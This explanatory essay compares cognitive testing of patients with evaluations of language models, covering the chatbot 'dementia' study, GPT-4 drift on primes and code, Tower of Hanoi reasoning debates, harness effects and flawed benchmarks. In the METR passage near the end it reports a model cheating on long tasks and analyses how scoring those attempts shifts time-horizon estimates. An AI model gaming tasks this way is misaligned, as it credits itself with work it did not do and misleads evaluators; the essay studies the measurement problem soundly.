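Four of the chatbots lost both points for location. Claude, for example, answered that the place and city depended on where the user was. The article jokes that patients with dementia often deflect the question in the same way, and that the chatbots were in data centres. But a chatbot with no information about its data centre cannot work out where it is, however well it reasons. With these two points, ChatGPT 4 and Claude would have scored 27, which is normal.

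Claude also described in words the correct trail between the numbers and letters, but got no point because it failed to draw the trail. That point would have raised its score to 26.

However, the way the chatbots had to answer does not fully explain their low scores. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024 and found widespread problems even though the models did not have to draw. They chose a matching picture, judged whether two pictures differed, answered yes or no, or named an object. Models of that generation therefore probably had difficulty interpreting images as well as producing them.

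The Stroop test results in the *BMJ* study support the same conclusion. In one part of this test, a person sees the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Only ChatGPT 4o passed this part, and some of the other chatbots gave colours that matched neither the word nor the ink. A person distracted by the word would probably say "red", so an answer of "green" suggests that the chatbot misread the image.

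The response format is also unlikely to explain the Gemini models' failure to recall five words, since the answer was ordinary text. Gemini 1.5 produced four of the words after a hint, so it may have had access to them all along, though a hint also makes a word easier to guess.

### Older models and ageing

Dayan and colleagues reported that "older" chatbots, meaning those released earlier, did worse, as older patients tend to. Gemini 1.0 scored six points lower than Gemini 1.5, which came out less than a year later, and they suggested that this may indicate "rapidly progressing dementia".

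The researchers would have had to test the same model at least twice to find a decline. Gemini 1.0 may have scored just as badly on the day of its release, in which case the gap shows only that Google's next model was better. A reader of *Age against the machine*, a Language Log post about the article, pointed out that impairment is a state and decline is a process. Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou made a similar objection in a letter to the journal, according to Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*. They wanted tests repeated over time, particularly after major updates.

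ChatGPT 4o scored one point higher than ChatGPT 4 because it copied the cube. Its first attempt was wrong, and it succeeded only after the researchers told it to use ASCII art. Without that instruction, the two versions would have had the same score.

In another letter, Aya Awwad asked why anyone would test chatbots on drawing and orientation when their likely hospital work is summarising and processing text. Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally. The study was partly a criticism of research that presents chatbots as full substitutes for doctors, so the team questioned the chatbots as they would patients and did not look for the most effective prompts. The team also states in the article that its medical terms are metaphors.

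The study works to some extent as a criticism of such research. Chatbots had outscored neurologists in a board examination, yet none of these five could set the hands of a clock correctly. A neurologist who passed the examination almost certainly could, so the examination may be much less informative about a chatbot than about a person. But this argument doesn't require a diagnosis of dementia, and many readers didn't realize the diagnosis was a joke. BMJ Group (2024) noted in its press release that brains and language models differ but also repeated the line about "virtual patients", and several news outlets reported the decline as a serious finding.

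Testing chatbots exactly like patients also makes low scores harder to interpret. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* (2024), an Italian study that also kept to the human procedures, acknowledges that better prompts might have prevented some of the errors. It warns that researchers can repeat such a study properly only with access to a "frozen" model that the company no longer updates.

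A later preprint, *Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models*, gave the MoCA and two other screens to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran each test three times, which helps distinguish a stable weakness from a single bad answer. But comparing eight models still cannot show whether any one of them is getting worse.

### The same test in a second language

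The MoCA can also mislead when healthy people take it. Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, studied 200 cognitively healthy adults from Somali, Chinese and South Asian communities in Yorkshire. They took all the tests in English, which was a second language for many of them. Only 52.5% reached the normal range on the MoCA, while 96.5% passed the Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS) and 98% passed the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE), an extension of the RUDAS.

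The RUDAS and MCE avoid tasks such as repeating sentences and repeatedly subtracting a number, which depend more on language and schooling. People with better English scored significantly higher on the MoCA but not on the other two. In a spoken fluency task, some Somali speakers asked to list words beginning with P gave words such as "book" and "bank", because Somali has no P sound. An examiner who didn't know this might mistake those answers for confusion.

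Lowering the MoCA's pass mark from 26 to 23 raised the share who passed to 80.5%. At that mark, English proficiency no longer significantly predicted who passed, but years of education still did. A lower pass mark reduces the number of healthy people who fail without removing the demands that made them fail, and more people with early dementia may also pass.

The usual pass mark produces many false alarms in other groups too. Illingworth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of mixed clinical populations in which the MoCA detected 93.7% of people with mild cognitive impairment but correctly cleared only 58.8% of those without it. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have the condition. About 28 of them would fail the test, and so would about 29 of the other 70. Roughly half of the failing scores would come from people without the condition, so a score of 25 is weak evidence of impairment even in a person.

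The high pass rates on the RUDAS and MCE do not prove that these tests are better at finding dementia. Everyone in the Yorkshire study was healthy, so a test that passes everyone, with or without dementia, would have had a perfect record. Illingworth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how many people with dementia these tests would miss. The first version of the GPT-4 study had the same gap because it asked only about prime numbers.

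### Five hundred prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the same models at different times, which the chatbot dementia study did not do. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots, or fixed copies, of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, they asked whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17,077, was prime, and told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no.

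GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. In *Researchers Chart Alarming Decline in ChatGPT Response Quality*, Tom's Hardware said the fall confirmed users' complaints that ChatGPT was getting worse.

But all 500 numbers were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. A program that always answered "prime" would score 100% on this set, and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score 0%, although neither could tell primes from composites.

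More generally, suppose a share *p* of the numbers are prime, and a model answers "prime" to a share *q* of the questions without regard to the number. Its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

If every number is prime, *p* is 1 and the accuracy is *q*, so the score measures how often the model says "prime". The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% could therefore come entirely from a change in the model's usual guess. If half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% whatever *q* is.

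Narayanan and Kapoor tested this explanation by giving the same models 500 composite numbers. They multiplied pairs of primes to get numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that most of the reported fall came from the choice of numbers.

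Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the models usually only pretended to check for divisors. In one answer, the March GPT-4 listed all the primes it needed to test, then said that none of them divided the number, without showing any division. Other answers contained more real arithmetic. For 2,647, the March version gave the correct result for every prime from 11 to 47 and made only one error, when dividing by 7. For 4,323, it correctly worked out that dividing by 3 gives 1,441, but claimed there was a remainder and called the number prime. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the line between checking and pretending to check is unclear.

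### A mixed set and the last digit

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, so that half the numbers in the set were prime. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter version of the study for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gives the same figures.

The June version scored 51.1%, almost exactly what it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. If it still got only 2.4% of the primes right, it must have got 99.8% of the composites right to reach that score, which means it called nearly every number composite.

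A very simple rule could match the March result, even though that result looks like real skill. Chen and colleagues drew their new composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or about 84% overall. The table compares this rule with the two constant answers. Its last column is for a set of half primes and half composites of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor used.

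| Way of answering | All numbers prime | Half prime, any composites | Half prime, composites without small factors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the number is even or ends in 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| Correct check for divisors | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it got about 70% of the composites right. That is only three percentage points better than the last-digit rule, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 500. The score gives little reason to think GPT-4 used a more sophisticated method than the rule, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the rule.

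The revised test addresses part of the criticism. A change in the model's default guess cannot by itself lower accuracy on a balanced set, so the June version did separate primes from composites less well than the March version. But the March version may have recognised only the obvious composites, so the new figures don't show that GPT-4 was ever able to test whether a number is prime, and therefore don't show that it lost that ability.

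### Reasoning that no longer appeared

Chen and colleagues think the June version did worse partly because it stopped reasoning step by step. Its answers to the original prime questions averaged 3.8 characters, compared with 821 in March. The researchers checked this explanation with another task in the revised study. They asked each version how many "happy" numbers there were in a short range, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, then 68, 100 and 1.

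| GPT-4 version | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version was slightly more accurate than the March one. The instruction added 57 points in March but only 3 in June. If the June version had become worse at the task in general, it should have scored lower in both columns. The large fall appeared only when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, which is evidence that the model's response to this instruction had changed.

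The comparison doesn't show whether the June version could still have solved the problems with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that it could. A model acquires its capabilities during a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for each update. Cheaper later training, called fine-tuning, changes how the model responds. This is a good reason to suspect a change in behaviour before a loss of capability. But they also point out that fine-tuning can suppress a capability, and to show that the reasoning was still there, someone would have to find a prompt that brought it back.

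### Correct code that failed to run

The programming test had a much clearer result. Chen and colleagues asked the models to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and to return only the code. They submitted each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June.

The June version often put formatting marks around its code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly. The judge treated the marks as part of the program and rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure, and that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. For the revised study, the researchers removed the extra text and submitted the code again.

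| Model version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing extra text |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose between March and June instead of falling. The rise, from 26 to 35 of the 50 problems, may be partly luck because there were so few problems. But luck cannot explain the gap between 10% and 70% for the June version, because both figures come from the same answers. The researchers changed only the scoring, whereas a patient who switches from speech to eye gaze has to take the test again.

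Formatting could also make a model appear to improve. In another test, GPT-4 had to search Wikipedia through a separate program and answer questions that required several facts. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but put it in a format the program could not read. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better formatting rather than better research.

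Even the test of whether GPT-4 followed instructions was sensitive to such details. When the researchers asked for a lower-case "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the share of answers that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5% in the June version, which used the brackets but kept capitalising the first letter.

Scores changed much less on some other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing examination fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while its score on a set of visual puzzles rose by about two points. A general decline would probably have lowered both.

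### Why the changes still mattered

Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically stopped working because of the formatting marks around the code, even though the code itself was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, since people spend a lot of time finding prompts that work and may have to start again after an update. James Zou told Fortune (2023) that the study's main message was that such changes happen and people need to keep monitoring the models.

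Researchers monitoring a model have to know how much its answers vary without an update. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 with a survey of opinions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. But 27% of the answers differed between the two versions, far more than random variation would explain. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, and in one refusal it answered that an AI has no personal opinions.

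Snapshots made these comparisons possible, but in 2023 OpenAI kept each one available for only a few months. Developers then had to move to a newer version, and researchers who thought of a better test could no longer try it on the old one.

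## AI systems whose output does not fit the test

When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from GPT-4's code, the score rose even though the model had not changed. With some language models, researchers can also test what the model has learned without having it write an answer.

### Asking a question and reading probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence. If a model is openly available, researchers can read these probabilities directly.

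Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same knowledge in two ways. One sentence pair was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the ungrammatical "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the direct method, a model passed if it gave the first sentence a higher probability than the second. In the other method, the model was shown both sentences and asked which was more grammatical, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They repeated the question with the sentences swapped, so that a general preference for "1" would not help. A badly formatted answer could not lower the score in either method, but the second also required the model to interpret the question and match each sentence to its number.

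Hu and Frank also compared free answers with a forced choice. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although many people first think of $3. For the forced choice, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and the tempting wrong one. They scored the free answer by reading what the model wrote.

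Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models generally did better with the direct method, which is less demanding, than when asked, and the gap tended to shrink as the models got larger. Hu and Frank mostly measured the gap in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is accuracy. For example, a small model that scored 80% by the direct method and 50% when asked would have a gap of 1.39, while a large one that scored 90% and 85% would have a gap of 0.46.

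The link between the gap and model size was statistically significant for completing number patterns, predicting the last word of a passage and judging grammar, but not for problems like the one about the coat. In the Pythia family of models, the gap hardly changed with size on several tasks. The researchers also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. Its abilities at number patterns and word prediction appeared earlier in training when they used the less demanding methods.

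Guessing may explain part of the gap between forced choice and free answers. A model with no relevant ability will give the right one of two answers the higher probability about half the time, but will almost never write it. On the coat problems, small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave much higher probabilities to other, stranger answers. If the right answer has a probability of 2%, the tempting one 1% and everything else 97%, the model passes the forced choice but writes the right answer only one time in 50, so the pass is poor evidence of reasoning. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because guessing succeeds half the time with either method.

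*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) repeated the grammar comparison with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and added a third method, a simple classifier trained to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using only the numbers inside the model. On syntax, the average score was 97% with the classifier, lower with the direct method, and 56.1% when the researchers asked the model. The models were all about the same size, so the study doesn't test whether the gap shrinks in larger ones.

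Three of the six were chat versions, trained further to follow instructions. They answered questions about grammar better than the original versions, but the classifier's scores barely changed. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds.

He and colleagues treat the classifier's score as the best measure of a model's knowledge, but the classifier may have found a distinction that the model never uses. As a kind of sham control, they replaced the model's internal numbers for each sentence with random ones and lowered the score if the classifier still succeeded. This guards against a classifier that memorises particular sentences, but works less well against one that learns the grammar for itself, because random numbers contain no information about the words.

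### Giving people and models the same test

Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that probabilities are a better measure of grammatical knowledge than answers to questions, and also warn that the same question can make different demands on people and models. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to work out what MNO becomes (MNQ). Webb and colleagues found that language models could match average human performance on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that rearranging the alphabet lowered the models' scores, and took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

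Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a program. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the models' lower scores. A critic could accept the same scores but answer that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of solving the puzzle, and so part of what it measures.

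A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeatedly processes its internal state before producing a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. Only the amount of processing had changed, so the first answer was weak evidence that the model could not solve the problem.

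Some models have learned a general method but still give wrong answers because something else interferes. Researchers found that small models trained on a form of addition could develop a method that worked for new sums while answers they had memorised earlier still interfered with their output. Their scores improved only after further training removed the memorised answers.

### The Tower of Hanoi

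These ideas became part of a public argument in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers gave them four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily larger.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest of *n* disks can move, the other *n* − 1 have to be on the spare peg. The largest disk then takes one move, and the others have to move again to end up on top of it. If T(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, then:

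T(*n*) = 2 × T(*n* − 1) + 1

One disk takes one move, so two disks take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. Each total is one less than a power of two. This pattern continues, because doubling 2^(*n*−1) − 1 and adding 1 gives 2^*n* − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and 20 need more than a million.

The models had to print the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each one. Extra moves did not matter as long as every move was legal and the stack reached the third peg. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, and could use up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 answers per puzzle size and filtered out those that did not follow the requested format. Stray formatting marks, which had spoiled GPT-4's code, are therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

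Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with larger stacks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they began to show less of their working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

The researchers also put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, but this did not help. It should have helped if the models had failed because they didn't know a method, so the problem probably lay in carrying out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues regard this as a serious limit on reasoning, but the result also fits models that already knew the method and made mistakes while applying it.

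### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the models' failures on the design of the test. Lawsen ran the experiments and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the answers to the largest puzzles were too long for the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. A model could therefore fail the largest puzzles however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised study.

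The limit can't explain failures with eight disks, because the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. When someone else repeated the test, one model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

Stopping early may explain some failures, but not those in which the model had already made a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues found that models typically made a wrong move well before the list ended, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

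Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate it reliably. The models could therefore produce the method as a program, but they may have reproduced one from their training data, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing the program also takes much less work than listing 32,767 moves. A model could know the method and still make a mistake in the full list, just as a person who knows how to do long division can make a mistake in a very long calculation.

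The objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was much stronger. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The researchers kept adding pairs but left the boat's capacity at three people. With six or more pairs, the puzzle has no solution, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

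Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from the revised study. They argue that their conclusion still holds, because the models mostly failed even the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

### What survived later tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both tests with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles and ran each one ten times. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

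The number of moves is a poor guide to the difficulty of River Crossing. When the boat holds four, one actor and agent can ferry all the other pairs across, one pair at a time. Adding pairs makes the solution longer but no harder to find. Gemini also had little difficulty with the smallest puzzles, which the models in the Apple study had mostly failed. It was a different model, so its success does not show that the earlier failures came from a faulty test.

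The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no single answer had to be long. It still began to struggle at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four. They often moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules or reaching the goal.

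In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed another possible obstacle, the need to remember where the disks were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time and saw the new position after each. The software blocked illegal moves. But the models began to fail on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often kept returning to the same positions.

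Having to write a long answer and track positions therefore does not explain the whole collapse. But moving one disk at a time may add its own difficulty, because the model has to work out at every turn where it is in its plan. Su and colleagues also suggest that a full solution may be easier because a model can repeat one it has memorised. They ran each test only once, so an unusual run could have affected the results.

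### A collapse without a breaking point

A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can fall steeply as disks are added even if its error rate per move is small and constant, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. If the model gets each move right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *T* moves without an error with probability *p*^*T*. Each extra disk roughly doubles *T*, so accuracy falls quickly. A sudden fall therefore does not by itself show that the model has stopped being able to reason.

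Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied repetitive tasks of this kind and found that the simple formula did not fit the results well. They propose that small errors build up across a long text and affect one another, until a wrong token becomes likely enough for the model to choose it. Their formula is:

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *c* is the length of the task, *r* is a rate of small errors and *q* is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, which is defined by an integral, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which covers only part of that integral. If *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares the two ideas using invented error rates and counts each move as one unit of length.

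| Disks | Moves | Independent errors in 0.2% of moves | Accumulating errors, with *q* = 2 and *r* = 0.00001 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 94% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% | 79% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% | 32% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% | 9% |

In the last column, accuracy stays close to 100% up to seven disks and then falls to 9% by ten. The imaginary model is the same in every row, so a collapse like this doesn't require a point at which reasoning breaks down.

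Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results very well, but with systematic deviations, and it failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed cause is right. A fixed error rate also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

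How much these errors matter depends on the claim. One slip in several hundred moves is weak evidence that a model cannot reason, but very good evidence that nobody should rely on it for a thousand exact steps without checks.

Adding checks and other software to a language model can change the test result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how MAKER, a system built from language models, completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million steps without a mistake. Single models had failed at far smaller puzzles. The success belongs to the whole system, including the software that divides up the work and combines the answers.

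### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it its task, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. The choice of harness made a large difference when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve in full. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

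The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any company's models. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text a model can use at a given moment. In a long task, managing context can mean deciding which earlier steps to keep in full and which to shorten or drop.

The higher score may mean that the Standard harness hid some of Astra's ability. Someone who solves puzzles well may fail a long one if they have to throw away their notes halfway through. If Astra had worked out how an environment behaved but later lost that information, better context management would have let it use what it had learned.

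Alternatively, the OpenAI features may have supplied part of the ability. Handling an unfamiliar environment may require deciding what is worth remembering. If software makes that decision, the score partly measures the software, much as an answer in facilitated communication can come from the helper. The Next Web took this view in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

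The two scores show that the harness affected performance, but not whether managing context is part of the ability being tested, which is a separate judgement. The headline also overstates the result, because the model did much of the work in both cases and the Standard condition also used a harness.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9% figure may be more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features, if their tasks resemble those in the test.

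### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

Faulty scoring can also lower a model's score. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check models' solutions to 500 software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

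That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The share of flawed tests is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the ones that models had trouble with. Even so, an honest and capable model could lose many points because of flawed tests.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This could raise scores, and it makes the flawed tests harder to correct for. If a test requires a particular function name that the problem never mentions, a model that solves the problem independently will probably fail, while one that has memorised the published solution will pass. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated it "Flawed" that September.

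Tests can also accept answers that they should reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

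An invented example shows why this choice matters. Suppose a model tries 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six.

| Treatment of cheating | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Leave those attempts out | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Count it as success | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. In this example, the tasks are beyond the horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in scoring can move that crossing point considerably.

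None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempt out works only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, the remaining attempts will make it look more capable than it is.

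METR considers the June figures unreliable. It had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates are far above that. The safest conclusion is that the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol is very uncertain.

A model's time horizon can also change even if nobody retests the model. In March 2026 METR published a correction, explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A five-hour horizon could become four hours. Anyone who compared an old estimate for one model with a corrected estimate for another could mistake the effect of the correction for a difference in ability.

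### Attention, refusals and exhausted budgets

Some of these failures resemble those of a tired or inattentive patient. A model may refuse a question, stop early or run out of tokens before it finishes. A scorer who looks only for the right answer will record a failure in each case, just as an examiner may record no response from a patient who has fallen asleep.

The reason for a low score is often easier to find in a model than in other subjects. Researchers can read a refusal, see where an answer stops and check how many tokens the model used. They can then raise the token limit and ask again. A model that starts afresh each time does not remember the first attempt, so there is no practice effect. Millière and Rathkopf cite research in which models did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they could use more tokens for their working. Failure under a low token limit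 is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do under a high one.

The claim that a model gave up is harder to justify. Shojaee and colleagues describe the shorter working on difficult puzzles as reduced reasoning effort, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model may implicitly recognise that it cannot solve a puzzle. But a token count does not show recognition, and training may have made long answers less likely in such cases. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they continued to use many tokens on puzzles they failed to solve.

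The word "attention" can also mislead. In a language model, it means a calculation of how much each earlier token affects the next one. Raju and Netrapalli think that small errors in this calculation cause many of the mistakes in long tasks. These small errors can occur when the computer is working perfectly, and have nothing to do with being awake or alert.

A model's answers can vary between attempts because the software usually picks each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues switched off this randomness in DeepSeek-R1, the model failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it solved 18.2% of the time with the randomness on. A patient who succeeds on the fifth attempt may have been more alert that day, but a different random choice is enough to explain why DeepSeek-R1 succeeds after several failures. If the attempts are months apart, the company may also have changed the model, as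 OpenAI did with GPT-4.

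## Designing comparisons that separate the explanations

The stroke patient in the opening example scored 12 when answering aloud in January and 22 when answering by eye gaze in June. Both the date and the response format changed, so either could explain the ten extra points. An examiner can separate their effects by using both formats on both dates.

| Explanation | January, speech | January, gaze | June, speech | June, gaze |
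|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly the format | 12 | 21 | 13 | 22 |
| Mostly change over time | 12 | 13 | 21 | 22 |
| Half of each | 12 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| Gaze helps only in June | 12 | 12 | 12 | 22 |

Every row contains the original 12 and 22, so those two scores are consistent with all the explanations. In the top row, eye gaze adds nine points on each date and the five months add one. In the next row, the months add nine points and eye gaze adds one. In the bottom row, the effect of the format depends on the date, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, the patient may have learned to control the eye tracker between January and June.

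The programming test in the GPT-4 study had this four-part structure, with two versions of the model and two scoring rules. Version and scoring rule interacted, since the rule affected only the June version's score.

It is too late to run the missing January session, but a spoken session in June would still help separate the explanations. A score of 13 would suggest an effect of format, and a score of 21 would suggest a change over time. In a progressive disease such as ALS, the patient may no longer be able to speak by the second date, so the examiner should introduce eye gaze early enough to test the patient in both formats.

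The comparison isolates the response format only if the rest of the task stays the same. Defining words aloud also requires more recall than choosing among four pictures, and leaves less room for a lucky guess. The examiner could instead show four numbered pictures in every session and have the patient answer either by saying the number of the matching picture or by looking at it.

### Good days and real changes

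A single sleepy or alert day could produce the results in any row of the table. The examiner can measure this day-to-day variation by repeating the test several times within a week, since subjects usually recover little in that time, except soon after a stroke.

Suppose four spoken sessions in one January week give scores of 8, 11, 13 and 16. They average 12, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If scores vary as much in June, the difference between one January session and one June session has a standard deviation of 4.8 even if the patient has not changed. A ten-point rise is about twice that. If the examiner averages four sessions in each month, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 2.4, and a ten-point rise is more than four times that.

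Averaging the scores does not remove the effect of a problem that lasts all week, so the examiner should also record the patient's sleep and medicines, rate their alertness before each session, and test at the same time of day in both months.

If both formats then show a rise of about ten points, the patient almost certainly performed better in June. The reason could be ordinary healing, practice with the test, a treatment, or greater alertness throughout the month. Crediting the improvement to a treatment requires a concurrent control, a group of people who went through the same months without it. In the amantadine trial, this was the placebo group.

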